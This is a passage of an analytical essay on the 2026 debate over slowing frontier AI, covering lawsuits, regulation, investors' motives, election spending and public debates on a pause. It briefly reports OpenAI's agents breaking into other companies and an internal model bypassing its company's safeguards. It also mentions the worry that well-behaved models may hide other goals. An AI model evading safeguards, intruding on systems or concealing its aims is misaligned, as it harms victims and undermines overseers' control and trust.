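Much of the nonprofits' case consists of statements by the executives, including Amodei's estimate that there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The nonprofits argue that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. This is a strong moral argument, but a warning about future AI doesn't prove that a company is breaking the law today. The hacking claims are stronger because those incidents have already happened and had identifiable victims. The day after the nonprofits sued, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

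Florida has made a narrower request. In June its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. In September he asked the judge to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails, and to keep children off ChatGPT while the case continues (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argued that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). By mid-November the court had not ruled.

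OpenAI says it paused training its most capable models after Uthmeier's September request and will not resume until it has more safeguards. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed, because an internal model had also bypassed the company's safeguards that month.

Judges have some advantages over the other possible decision-makers because they don't depend on AI companies for money or on the president for their jobs, and they can make executives hand over documents and testify under oath. But a judge has no staff to test models, and a case can take years while companies replace their models every few months. An order against five American companies would also leave everyone else free to continue. It is easier for a judge to award damages after a harm, as Sacks prefers, than to decide in advance which research is too dangerous.

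The nonprofits could win their case, and so could the subscribers who sued over the alleged slowdown agreement. A court would then have ordered the companies to stop while forbidding them to agree among themselves to do so. These orders would be consistent, because the subscribers object to rivals making the decision in private.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Some people fear the power to slow AI more than they fear AI. In the strongest version of this worry, governments could enforce a limit only by monitoring what everyone does with their computers. But the limits Amodei proposes would apply to a few companies with enormous data centres, which inspectors could visit without monitoring ordinary citizens.

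As Scott Alexander argued, a ban lasting decades would require regulators to keep lowering the limit on computing power until it covered computers that small businesses and private individuals own. Bostrom similarly argued in his 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that if some technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction, a civilisation might need extremely intrusive surveillance to survive. Opponents of a lasting ban can reasonably ask its supporters how they would avoid such surveillance.

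Governments could also abuse a power that covers only a few companies. Amodei warns that powerful AI could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy". An AI system could combine widely available information to work out private details about every citizen's life, and a fully automated drone army might follow unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. If a government restricted companies but not itself, it could end up with the best AI and nobody able to check how that AI was used. The American review process already raises this concern on a small scale. According to Fortune, officials keep a submitted model in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, during which the company's employees have limited access to it.

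Supporters of restriction can answer that leaving AI unrestricted also concentrates power. The first company to automate its research might pull far ahead of everyone else, and voters can't remove its chief executive. Amodei wants safeguards on government power, including limits on which dangers justify blocking a model and rules that hold officials accountable for autonomous weapons. These would help against an official who bends the rules, but less against a government that ignores them.

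### How legislators divide

American legislators are divided over who should regulate AI. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In July 2025, the Senate removed a version of this ban by 99 votes to 1, so nearly every Republican senator rejected a measure that most House Republicans had voted for as part of the larger bill.

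Congress had still not regulated frontier AI by November 2026, so more recent evidence comes from what politicians propose and say. Republicans disagree. Trump wants companies to police themselves, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warns that a moratorium would let China win the AI race. But Obernolte would require licensed evaluators to test frontier models, and Uthmeier wants a court to stop OpenAI from building new ones without oversight.

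Swenson reports that the Democrats who won control of Congress in November stress the need to regulate AI but do not agree on how. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, wants to stop the construction of AI data centres. The FRONTIER Act, Trahan's bill with Obernolte, would not restrict data centres, and it would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, all states that Democrats govern. A Democrat can therefore support strong regulation but oppose the act because it would move the decision from the states to Washington.

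Giving a federal agency the power to slow AI also means giving that power to whoever is president. Until January 2029, Trump's appointees would run any regulator Congress created. Democrats who want a regulator strong enough to stop a dangerous model would have to trust his administration with that power, and Republicans would have to accept that a Democratic president might inherit it.

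## How money bears on what people say

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, according to NDTV. A law that changed that value by a tenth would make or cost the company's owners almost $100 billion. Most of the best-known people in the dispute over slowing AI own shares in companies that a slowdown would affect, or sell things to those companies. Each side uses these financial interests to dismiss the other, although investors also have arguments for their views.

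### What investors argue

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he argued that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth and that AI could save a great many lives. He called deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been held back "a form of murder". Bostrom later counted similar deaths but weighed them against the chance that AI kills everyone. Andreessen had largely dismissed that risk in a June 2023 essay, where he called the idea of AI deciding to kill people a category error.

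Andreessen's firm takes a more practical position on policy. It wants the government to punish harmful uses of AI and leave developers free to build. According to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, the political network funded by Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation entrenches the biggest companies and helps China, and that one federal law should replace the states' laws.

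The point about big companies is serious. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI exempt small developers to avoid this. Investors can answer that legislators may lower the thresholds later, and that a start-up hoping to reach the frontier will eventually have to cross them.

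Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture investor who hosts the podcast *All-In* with David Sacks, worries about open source and competition. Anyone can download an open model and run it, so its developer cannot withdraw it or watch how people use it. A rule that requires either would in effect ban open models at the frontier. Open models also keep prices down, and customers would lose a cheap alternative if a law kept these models off the market. In mid-2026 the Chinese open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost about $5 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of input and a million of output, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $35. But nobody can recall a dangerous open model once people have copied it.

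Michael Burry, who became famous for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, thinks the frontier companies' talk of slowing down is self-serving. The Paper's *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (2026; roughly "Uproar over whether AI should brake") lists four points he made two days after Amodei's September essay:

1. Large language models are not AI and will not become artificial general intelligence, so there is nothing to slow down.
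2. Competitors are catching up quickly, and a slowdown favours the companies already in front.
3. Companies that want to sell shares to the public need hype, and claiming to be so powerful that you might be dangerous is hype.
4. Growth is slowing for reasons the companies can't control, and talk of safety gives them cover while their share offerings seem to slip.

Only the first point is about the technology, and it doesn't settle much. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July, whether or not those agents count as AI. The other three points are about motives, and they could all be true even if the danger is real.

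Burry has a financial interest too. O'Connell (2025) reported that he had bet against Nvidia and the software company Palantir with more than a billion dollars' worth of options. By October 2026 he was hoping for a market crash that would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from going public, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026).

Some investors favour limits. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 pause letter. Gage notes that in the 2026 elections Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backed a group allied with the pro-safety side. Staff of the trading firm Jane Street helped fund another such group.

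### What a motive can show

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that frontier AI is seriously dangerous, and a chief executive warns you that it is. You believe there is a 90% chance he would give this warning if the danger were real, and a 60% chance if it were not, because warnings help him sell his product. His warning should raise your estimate to about 14%. If the same warning came instead from an academic with nothing to gain, who was also 90% likely to give it if the danger were real but only 10% likely if it were not, it should raise your estimate from 10% to 50%.

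If the executive would warn you whatever the truth was, his warning is not evidence either way. Your estimate should stay at 10% and not drop below it, because a strong motive can make a statement worthless as evidence without making it false. Similarly, Jensen Huang would probably say that AI is safe even if it were not, since Nvidia sells the chips, but his arguments about testing may still be right.

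People's views can also shape their financial interests. People who worry about AI are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and people who expect it to go well are more likely to invest in start-ups. Their views would match their interests even if money had never changed anyone's mind. Altman made his remark about AI ending the world in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in 2016, five years before he and his colleagues founded Anthropic.

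What people do when their money and their stated beliefs conflict is more informative. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is hard to explain as salesmanship, though it doesn't show that his forecasts are right.

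The employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing are a weaker example of people speaking against their financial interests. Frontier companies pay staff partly in shares, so many signatories probably stood to lose money if a slowdown hurt their employer. But they asked only for the tools to slow down, which cost them no money at the time, and a slowdown that covered every company might not lower the value of their shares.

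### Rules that protect the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Andreessen's June 2023 essay described part of this problem with an older phrase, "Baptists and bootleggers". In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competition. Andreessen thought AI safety had both kinds of supporter, and that the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted protection from start-ups and open models.

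Sacks has made the charge against Amodei for years. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei responded on X, where he rarely posts. Baker's story is second-hand, and even if true it would show ambition more than a plan to capture regulators. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, reposted a Reason magazine article whose headline described the regulation Amodei wants as the kind "Anthropic can afford".

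*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a scholarly paper, argues that legislators cannot forecast technology well enough to write good laws early. It also argues that early laws have hidden drawbacks, including capture and biased enforcement, though it accuses nobody in particular. It favors letting judges adapt existing law case by case.

If Anthropic wanted regulation mainly to protect itself from competition, its proposals should cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic, and they should cover the companies trying to catch up with it. Some of its actions fit this pattern. Karpf points out that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. The bill that leaked in October, which has weak checks on developers, also fits.

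Fear of challengers explains Amodei's speed limit much less well. The limit would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up two years behind could keep catching up while Anthropic waited to use each new model in its research.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argues that a pause does not fit the pattern of regulatory capture. Companies that capture a regulator usually want to keep selling while the rules hold back their rivals. A pause would hold back the leading company's own next product, and the leader has the most to lose when everyone stops improving.

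A pause could still be profitable if every company joined it. A hypothetical company might earn $50 billion a year from its existing models and spend $40 billion a year developing new ones. If all developers stopped for a year, it could save most of the $40 billion and keep nearly all its customers, because no competitor would have anything better to offer. If it stopped alone, it would save the same amount but could lose its customers to companies that kept going. Commentators have made the same point about Anthropic. The Paper cites an Axios report of the view that pacing could improve the company's finances by reducing its computing costs.

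Economists would call an agreement among companies to pause together a cartel, which is why Sacks objected to waiving antitrust law. So Tabarrok's argument works well for a company that slows down alone, but less well for a joint pause. Still, a joint pause would be profitable only if it covered cheaper rivals, such as Chinese developers of open models, and the companies could get out of computing contracts they had already signed.

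### Danger as advertising

Warning that an AI product might take over the internet can also make it sound capable of a lot of useful work. When Anthropic published figures on how much of its own code Claude wrote, it presented them as evidence that AI research might get out of control. A customer who wanted to spend less on programmers could see the same figures as a reason to buy Claude.

If companies warn about AI for financial gain, they should warn more when they are raising money and stop when the warnings start to reduce sales. The timing of Anthropic's share offering fits this explanation. Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September, the company filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October, and trading began in November. Karpf notes that before the offering, Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion and had made a profit in two consecutive quarters. Anthropic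 argues that going public could improve safety because public companies have to be more transparent.

OpenAI did the opposite. Altman said in September that it would not go public in 2026 because of everything happening with safety, and that it was under no pressure to. Burry's four points can explain this too. He treats safety talk as hype when a company sells shares and as an excuse when it doesn't, so neither choice can be used to test his theory.

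Huang's complaint that doom talk frightens investors away also contradicts Burry's theory that executives who warn about AI are helping their own fundraising. Both may be partly right, since a warning can attract investors to one company while turning voters against the whole industry.

Anthropic lost business in early 2026 because of its limits on how its models could be used. The Defense Department asked it to remove certain restrictions from its contract, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. A company that kept such limits only for publicity would have had good reason to give way, although Fudan University researchers describe how Anthropic had made the limits part of its brand, so giving way would also have hurt its business.

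The two motives are hard to separate because Anthropic sells trustworthiness. If customers will pay more for a careful company, being careful and advertising it are both good business. This is how Amodei's "race to the top" is supposed to work. It also means that Anthropic's behavior while caution is profitable is weak evidence of how it would behave if caution became unprofitable. If Lifland is right that the November delay to training barely slowed the company, the delay was a weak test of this.

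### Investment that makes delay expensive

Before Anthropic called for a slowdown, it had agreed to $517 billion of computing deals in eleven months, according to The Paper. The deals cover 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, which will come online over the next few years. OpenAI's commitments were larger. In late 2025 the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with about $13 billion of annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Switzer quotes Altman as replying, "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer." The commitments equaled more than 100 years of revenue at that rate, so they made sense only if OpenAI grew enormously.

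People with bills like these are likely to resist any delay to that growth. Huang, whose company supplies most of the chips, is the firmest opponent of a slowdown among the chief executives, as one would expect. Altman and Amodei asked for pacing even though their companies owe the money. This is only weak evidence against the idea that investment decides what people say, because pacing would let both companies go on selling their existing models, and neither has agreed to a pause that would leave its data centres idle. Their contracts may matter more later, when the payments fall due and slowing down means giving up revenue they were counting on.

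By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

Much of the money is borrowed. The Bank of England warned in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal described by Fortune (2025), Nvidia announced that it would invest $10 billion in Anthropic, which would spend $30 billion on Microsoft cloud services that run on Nvidia's chips. If Anthropic's growth slowed, Nvidia could lose money as an investor and as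 a supplier, and Microsoft could lose a large customer.

The cost of a slowdown depends on what it stops. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 5% interest to build data centres and expects them to earn $30 billion a year. If a ban left them idle for a year, the company would lose the $30 billion and still owe $5 billion in interest, while its chips became a year more out of date. If a limit applied only to training, the company could still use the chips to serve existing models. If that earned two-thirds as much, the company would lose $10 billion.

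Shareholders take such losses first. Lenders lose money only if the borrower can't pay, which is unlikely for Microsoft or Alphabet because they have other profitable businesses. The risk is greater for a data-centre builder whose only tenant is an AI company. Share prices could fall by much more than a year's lost earnings, because they depend on what investors expect in later years. The bank thought that some share prices still looked "stretched" and that they depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

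A slowdown could disappoint those investors, but cheap competition or weak demand could too, so the bank's warning is not an argument for going faster. It does mean that each year companies borrow to build, slowing AI gets more expensive and more people have a reason to oppose it. Anyone who thinks a slowdown will eventually be necessary should prefer to start before those debts grow.

### Money in the 2026 elections

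Political spending is easier to measure than sincerity because groups that spend money on American elections report it to the Federal Election Commission. By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms, according to a tracker of these filings cited by Gage. Of this, groups that favour faster development and lighter regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour stronger safeguards or oppose the industry's power spent $44.4 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

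| Groups | Main funders | What they want | Results in contested general-election races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation and one national standard | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won a House seat in Florida |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to a linked nonprofit); Amodei ($1 million) | Binding rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
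| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make money from the AI industry a political liability | Every candidate they opposed lost |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not go towards elections. The donations still support an organisation whose allies campaign for the kind of law Anthropic wants.

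The results are weak evidence of how persuasive the money was. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so Republicans lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs together had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

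The most expensive fight was in June, in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. The accelerationist group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Brockman and Amodei funded opposing networks, even though both help run frontier companies with enormous computing bills and would gain from rules that kept new competitors out. Their financial interests are not identical, since Anthropic depends more on a reputation for caution. But if financial interest largely determined views on regulation, the two should have been much closer. Brockman's position is hard to infer from his spending, because five months after the New York primary he and Altman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes.

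## Public debates on stage and in writing

What someone stands to gain is weak evidence about whether they are right. A debate can be more informative because the other side gets to respond.

A debate about slowing AI is most useful when it finds a shared crux, a question whose answer could change either side's view. Suppose an opponent of a pause says she would support one if nobody can reliably detect hidden aims in a model by the end of 2027, and a supporter says he would drop his demand if somebody can. They still disagree, but they know which question to investigate. If he would want a pause either way, the answer could change only her mind, and they should look for another question.

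### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Canadian series Munk Debates sold out Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall with a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists the speakers. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

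Each speaker had six minutes, followed by a short rebuttal. They then held an open discussion for about 40 minutes and gave closing statements. Equal time stops the more famous or more talkative side from taking over, and the audience hears each case from someone who believes it. The discussion also lets speakers press each other. When LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, Tegmark estimated the asteroid risk at one in 100 million and the AI risk at above 10%. The audience learned how far apart the two men were but didn't learn why they disagreed.

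The motion did not address whether to slow AI. In the written debate three months later on pausing AI, all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but several opposed a pause. Someone who worried more about misinformation and bias, as Mitchell did, could vote against the motion and still want strict rules. Because the motion gave no date or probability, a listener who put the risk at 5% could reasonably have voted either way.

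The motion also left unclear whether to count future safety work. LeCun accepted that AI could go wrong but said that people would prevent it. Bengio and Tegmark said that people had to take the danger seriously to prevent it. The motion put them on opposite sides even though these claims are compatible, since LeCun was predicting that people would do the work and his opponents were explaining why they should.

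The two-sided format hid a disagreement about when superhuman AI might arrive. Bengio thought it might be 5 to 20 years away, and LeCun thought it possible once researchers had found some missing elements, but Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future. LeCun was closer to his opponents on this question than to his own partner. A good crux for LeCun and Bengio might have been whether anyone can show in advance that a human-level system will stay under control, but Mitchell could have ignored the answer because she thought no such system was coming.

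Listeners can also lose track of what a number refers to. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt (2023) first listed Bengio's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

### What the vote counts

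Support for the motion among the Munk audience fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports this three-point swing and declares LeCun and Mitchell the winners, although almost two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

In such debates, the audience usually votes before and after, and Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* explains that the side with the larger percentage change wins. The rule is reasonable, because otherwise the side that was more popular at the start would nearly always win. But the result is weak evidence of how many people changed their minds.

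If 100 people vote 60–40 for a motion before a debate and 55–45 for it afterwards, the side against wins by gaining five points. Perhaps only five people changed their minds, all from for to against. The result would be the same if 45 people changed their minds, with 25 moving to against and 20 moving to for. As many as 85 could have switched, if 45 of the 60 supporters and all 40 opponents changed sides.

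Munk Debates (2023) announced six days after the event that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. But if the same people voted both times, the result is consistent with anywhere from 3% to 69% of them having switched.

Large numbers of people sometimes switch in both directions. The American series Intelligence Squared, now called Open to Debate, began recording individual switches in 2012, and *Winning a Debate* analyses 88 of its debates. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, support fell by one percentage point, from 57% to 56%. But 26% of supporters had switched to opposing, 44% of opponents had switched to supporting, and most of the undecided had picked a side. About 43 in every 100 people had changed their answer, including a few who had become undecided.

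The side in favour lost that debate under the usual rule, even though it had won over a larger share of its opponents and a larger share of the undecided. This happened in six of the 88 debates. A side that starts out popular has more supporters to lose and fewer people to win over, so the usual rule puts it at a disadvantage. When the side in favour started with at least 60% support, it lost six times out of seven, though seven debates are too few to prove much.

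It also closely fits the Munk result. If both teams had been equally persuasive, each converting a tenth of the other's supporters, Bengio and Tegmark would have lost about 6.7% of the audience and gained 3.3%. The vote would have gone from 67–33 to 64–36, as it did.

The vote cannot show which team argued better, because perhaps nobody changed their mind. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. If 50% of the people who opposed the motion and 44% of those who supported it answered the email, the result would have been 64–36 even with no one switching sides.

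### What wins a debate

The Munk swing was small for a subject of this kind. Across 119 Intelligence Squared debates, the winning side gained an average of 10.3 points in the vote, according to Open to Debate's *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2022). The median shift was 15.3 points on science and technology, compared with 7.6 on politics. Open to Debate suggests that audiences know less about science and have fewer party loyalties to guide them. That may be why 92% of the Munk audience said beforehand that they were open to changing their minds.

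*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) analysed the transcripts of 108 Intelligence Squared debates to find out what persuades audiences. The researchers first identified the words that each side used unusually often in its opening speeches. Then they looked for new words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side took up at least twice. Winners took up more of their opponents' new points than losers did, and moved further away from the points they had prepared. A computer model that used only these patterns picked the winner 63% to 65% of the time, slightly more often than one that counted laughter and applause.

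Debaters therefore do better when they respond to each other, which is a point in favour of the format. But they mostly respond to attack. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 of the shared points by hand and found that opponents challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in only seven. Most of the others were false matches, often because the speakers used the same word for different ideas.

*Winning on the Merits* (2017) used 118 transcripts from the same series to predict debate results from the content and style of what speakers said. It warns that these debates are more structured than most public debates and have more educated speakers and audiences. A televised argument about AI may therefore reward worse debating habits.

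Even with an ideal audience, the swing rule discourages speakers from naming a crux. A speaker who says what evidence would change her mind gives the other team a line for its closing statement, and she may lose votes if she concedes a point. Speakers gain more by defending their whole position and finding the weakest part of their opponents' case, which may not be the part that matters most.

Debates may have benefits that the vote doesn't measure. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Open to Debate, says he often talks to people who voted the same way twice but found the other side's arguments more respectable than they had expected. He is not a neutral judge of his own events, but if he is right, this could make a later compromise easier.

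### A talk at Harvard

At a public event on 11 March 2026, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a survey that followed individuals instead of adding up votes. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. The event was a talk followed by questions, not a debate. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety.

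In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom answered both before and after. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

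The more people already knew about the subject, the less they moved towards Soares's view.

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

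These groups started with similar estimates and diverged during the event. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, such as the argument that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. But only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, which could easily be chance. A simpler explanation for the overall pattern is that people who already knew Soares's arguments had less to learn. After the Munk Debate, a commenter who sided with LeCun and Mitchell wrote that he had moved towards Bengio, mostly because he already knew his own side's points.

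The result probably overstates how much such an event would affect other people. The audience had chosen to hear a talk based on a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate was already about 50% before the talk, whereas AI researchers gave 5% in response to a similar question in 2023. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

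The wording was better than the Munk motion's in one respect, because everyone had to assume that companies went ahead unimpeded, so nobody could give a low number just because they expected governments to step in. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but the survey had no question on whether to slow AI.

People also became more confident, including many with little previous knowledge. This is a mixed result, because hearing one person's case for an hour may make newcomers more confident than they should be, even if the moderator questions it well. Kestin was also relaying other people's objections, so while he could ask Soares what would change his mind, nobody on stage could say what would change the objectors' minds.

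### Hendrycks and Hodak on a pause

The question of slowing AI came up directly at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a panel that included Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation. The moderator, Michael Barbaro, said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until a few hours earlier.

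Hendrycks wanted an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling their existing models. During the pause, they would make those models more reliable, block ways around their safeguards, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years and the country now needed "a more blunt intervention".

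Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection addresses a concrete proposal, which makes it more useful than arguing over the Munk motion. The objection is weak while only a few large data centres can manage the largest training runs, but it would grow stronger during the indefinite pause Hendrycks wanted, because training gets cheaper every year.

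If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by three quarters each year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years and about $1,000 in ten. Inspectors could stop billion-dollar runs without watching ordinary people, but they could not stop thousand-dollar runs that way. On these invented numbers, Hodak's objection is weak for the first few years and strong after ten.

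That suggests both men might agree that their dispute depends on how many years a government could enforce the pause by monitoring only large data centres. Thirty years would remove much of Hodak's objection, but if enforcement would work for only three, Hendrycks needs either an end date or a plan for what comes next. Researchers could study the question by measuring how quickly training costs fall.

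The speakers also disagreed about the term AGI, which Hodak said already describes today's models. This disagreement matters less here, because a limit on the size of training runs works the same way whatever people call the resulting models.

Hendrycks also addressed the argument that a pause would lead to deaths by delaying new medicines. He said that, apart from Google, the frontier companies have very few people working on healthcare, and some have one person or none. If so, pausing their largest models would delay less medical research than the companies' promises suggest. Supporters of acceleration could answer that other researchers use those companies' general models and would benefit from better ones. The disagreement is then about how much medicine depends on the next frontier model, which is a narrower question and easier to investigate than whether AI is good for humanity.

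Panels do not usually end with a vote, so speakers have less reason to try to win over the audience. They also have less time to pursue any one point. Five guests shared this panel, and one arrived with 18 minutes left.

In another format, speakers argue against their own side. *Anti Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy* describes an experiment with Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ball, who writes about AI policy. They first debated in the usual way whether the government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and the heads of technology companies. Then each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own, and look for a solution that combined the two. Attacking your own case is a good way to find a crux, because it shows which objections you take seriously. But the organiser's question was very broad, and two people who agree that the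 government should step in can still want completely different laws.

### The written debate on a pause

In a written debate, participants have time to define their terms and check facts, and they don't have to please a live audience. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited a group of researchers and campaigners to debate an AI pause on an online forum. Three posted on the first day, and the others followed one at a time. Readers and participants could comment on every post.

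The participants had weeks to write but never agreed on what a pause was. Some meant a short halt just before AI became dangerous, and others meant a ban that might last decades, so it was hard to tell whose position an argument opposed. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, warned that a temporary pause could become permanent, as temporary bans on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering had. That possibility is a serious problem for someone who wants a six-month pause, but someone who wants to stop AI for decades may welcome it.

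Other contributions fit neither side. Quintin Pope, then at Oregon State University, worried most that AI would concentrate power in governments and large companies. He would have supported rules that helped small laboratories catch up, and opposed rules that left AI to a few supposedly safer companies.

Most of the writers also did not engage with one another. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten, "Most people posted their manifesto and went home." The main exception was the discussion under Nora Belrose's article against a pause, where people still spent much of the time working out what they were arguing about.

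One argument there was about what the history of nuclear weapons implied for a pause on AI. Gerald Monroe, a commenter, thought a pause was impossible because many countries had built nuclear weapons. David Manheim thought a pause could work because treaties had limited their spread, and he also cited the successful bans on human cloning and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Belrose thought most such treaties fail and that one strong enough to stop AI would need some degree of global tyranny. Manheim answered that treaties can do some good without fully succeeding, and that none had led to tyranny so far.

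Manheim publicly changed his mind on several points. Monroe convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued, though not that it was nearly impossible. Barnett mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, which was longer than he had thought. Belrose convinced him that the two sides differed much more in their predictions than in their values.

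Manheim noticed that people who were optimistic about alignment tended to oppose a pause. He also thought that most pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. So whether alignment succeeds looks like a crux both sides might accept, but the two sides could not agree on what would count as evidence. Belrose pointed out that developers had trained language models to behave well, for example by refusing to make racist remarks. Her critics replied that good behaviour might only hide other goals, so it proved nothing and might even be worrying.

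If only one side treats good behaviour by AI models as evidence, more of it will not bring the two sides together. They would need to agree in advance on a test whose result both would interpret the same way, such as how models act when they believe nobody is watching. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are harder to explain away than a chatbot's politeness, but optimists can still blame them on poor security rather than a deeper failure of alignment.

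### A joint article by rival forecasters

*AI 2027* predicts a rapid transformation, and *AI as Normal Technology* predicts a slow one. The two sides argued in public for months after April 2025, and some of their members debated one-to-one. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side disputed six of its opponents' claims, including that advanced AI would spread slowly through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a middle ground was hard to find, partly because people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

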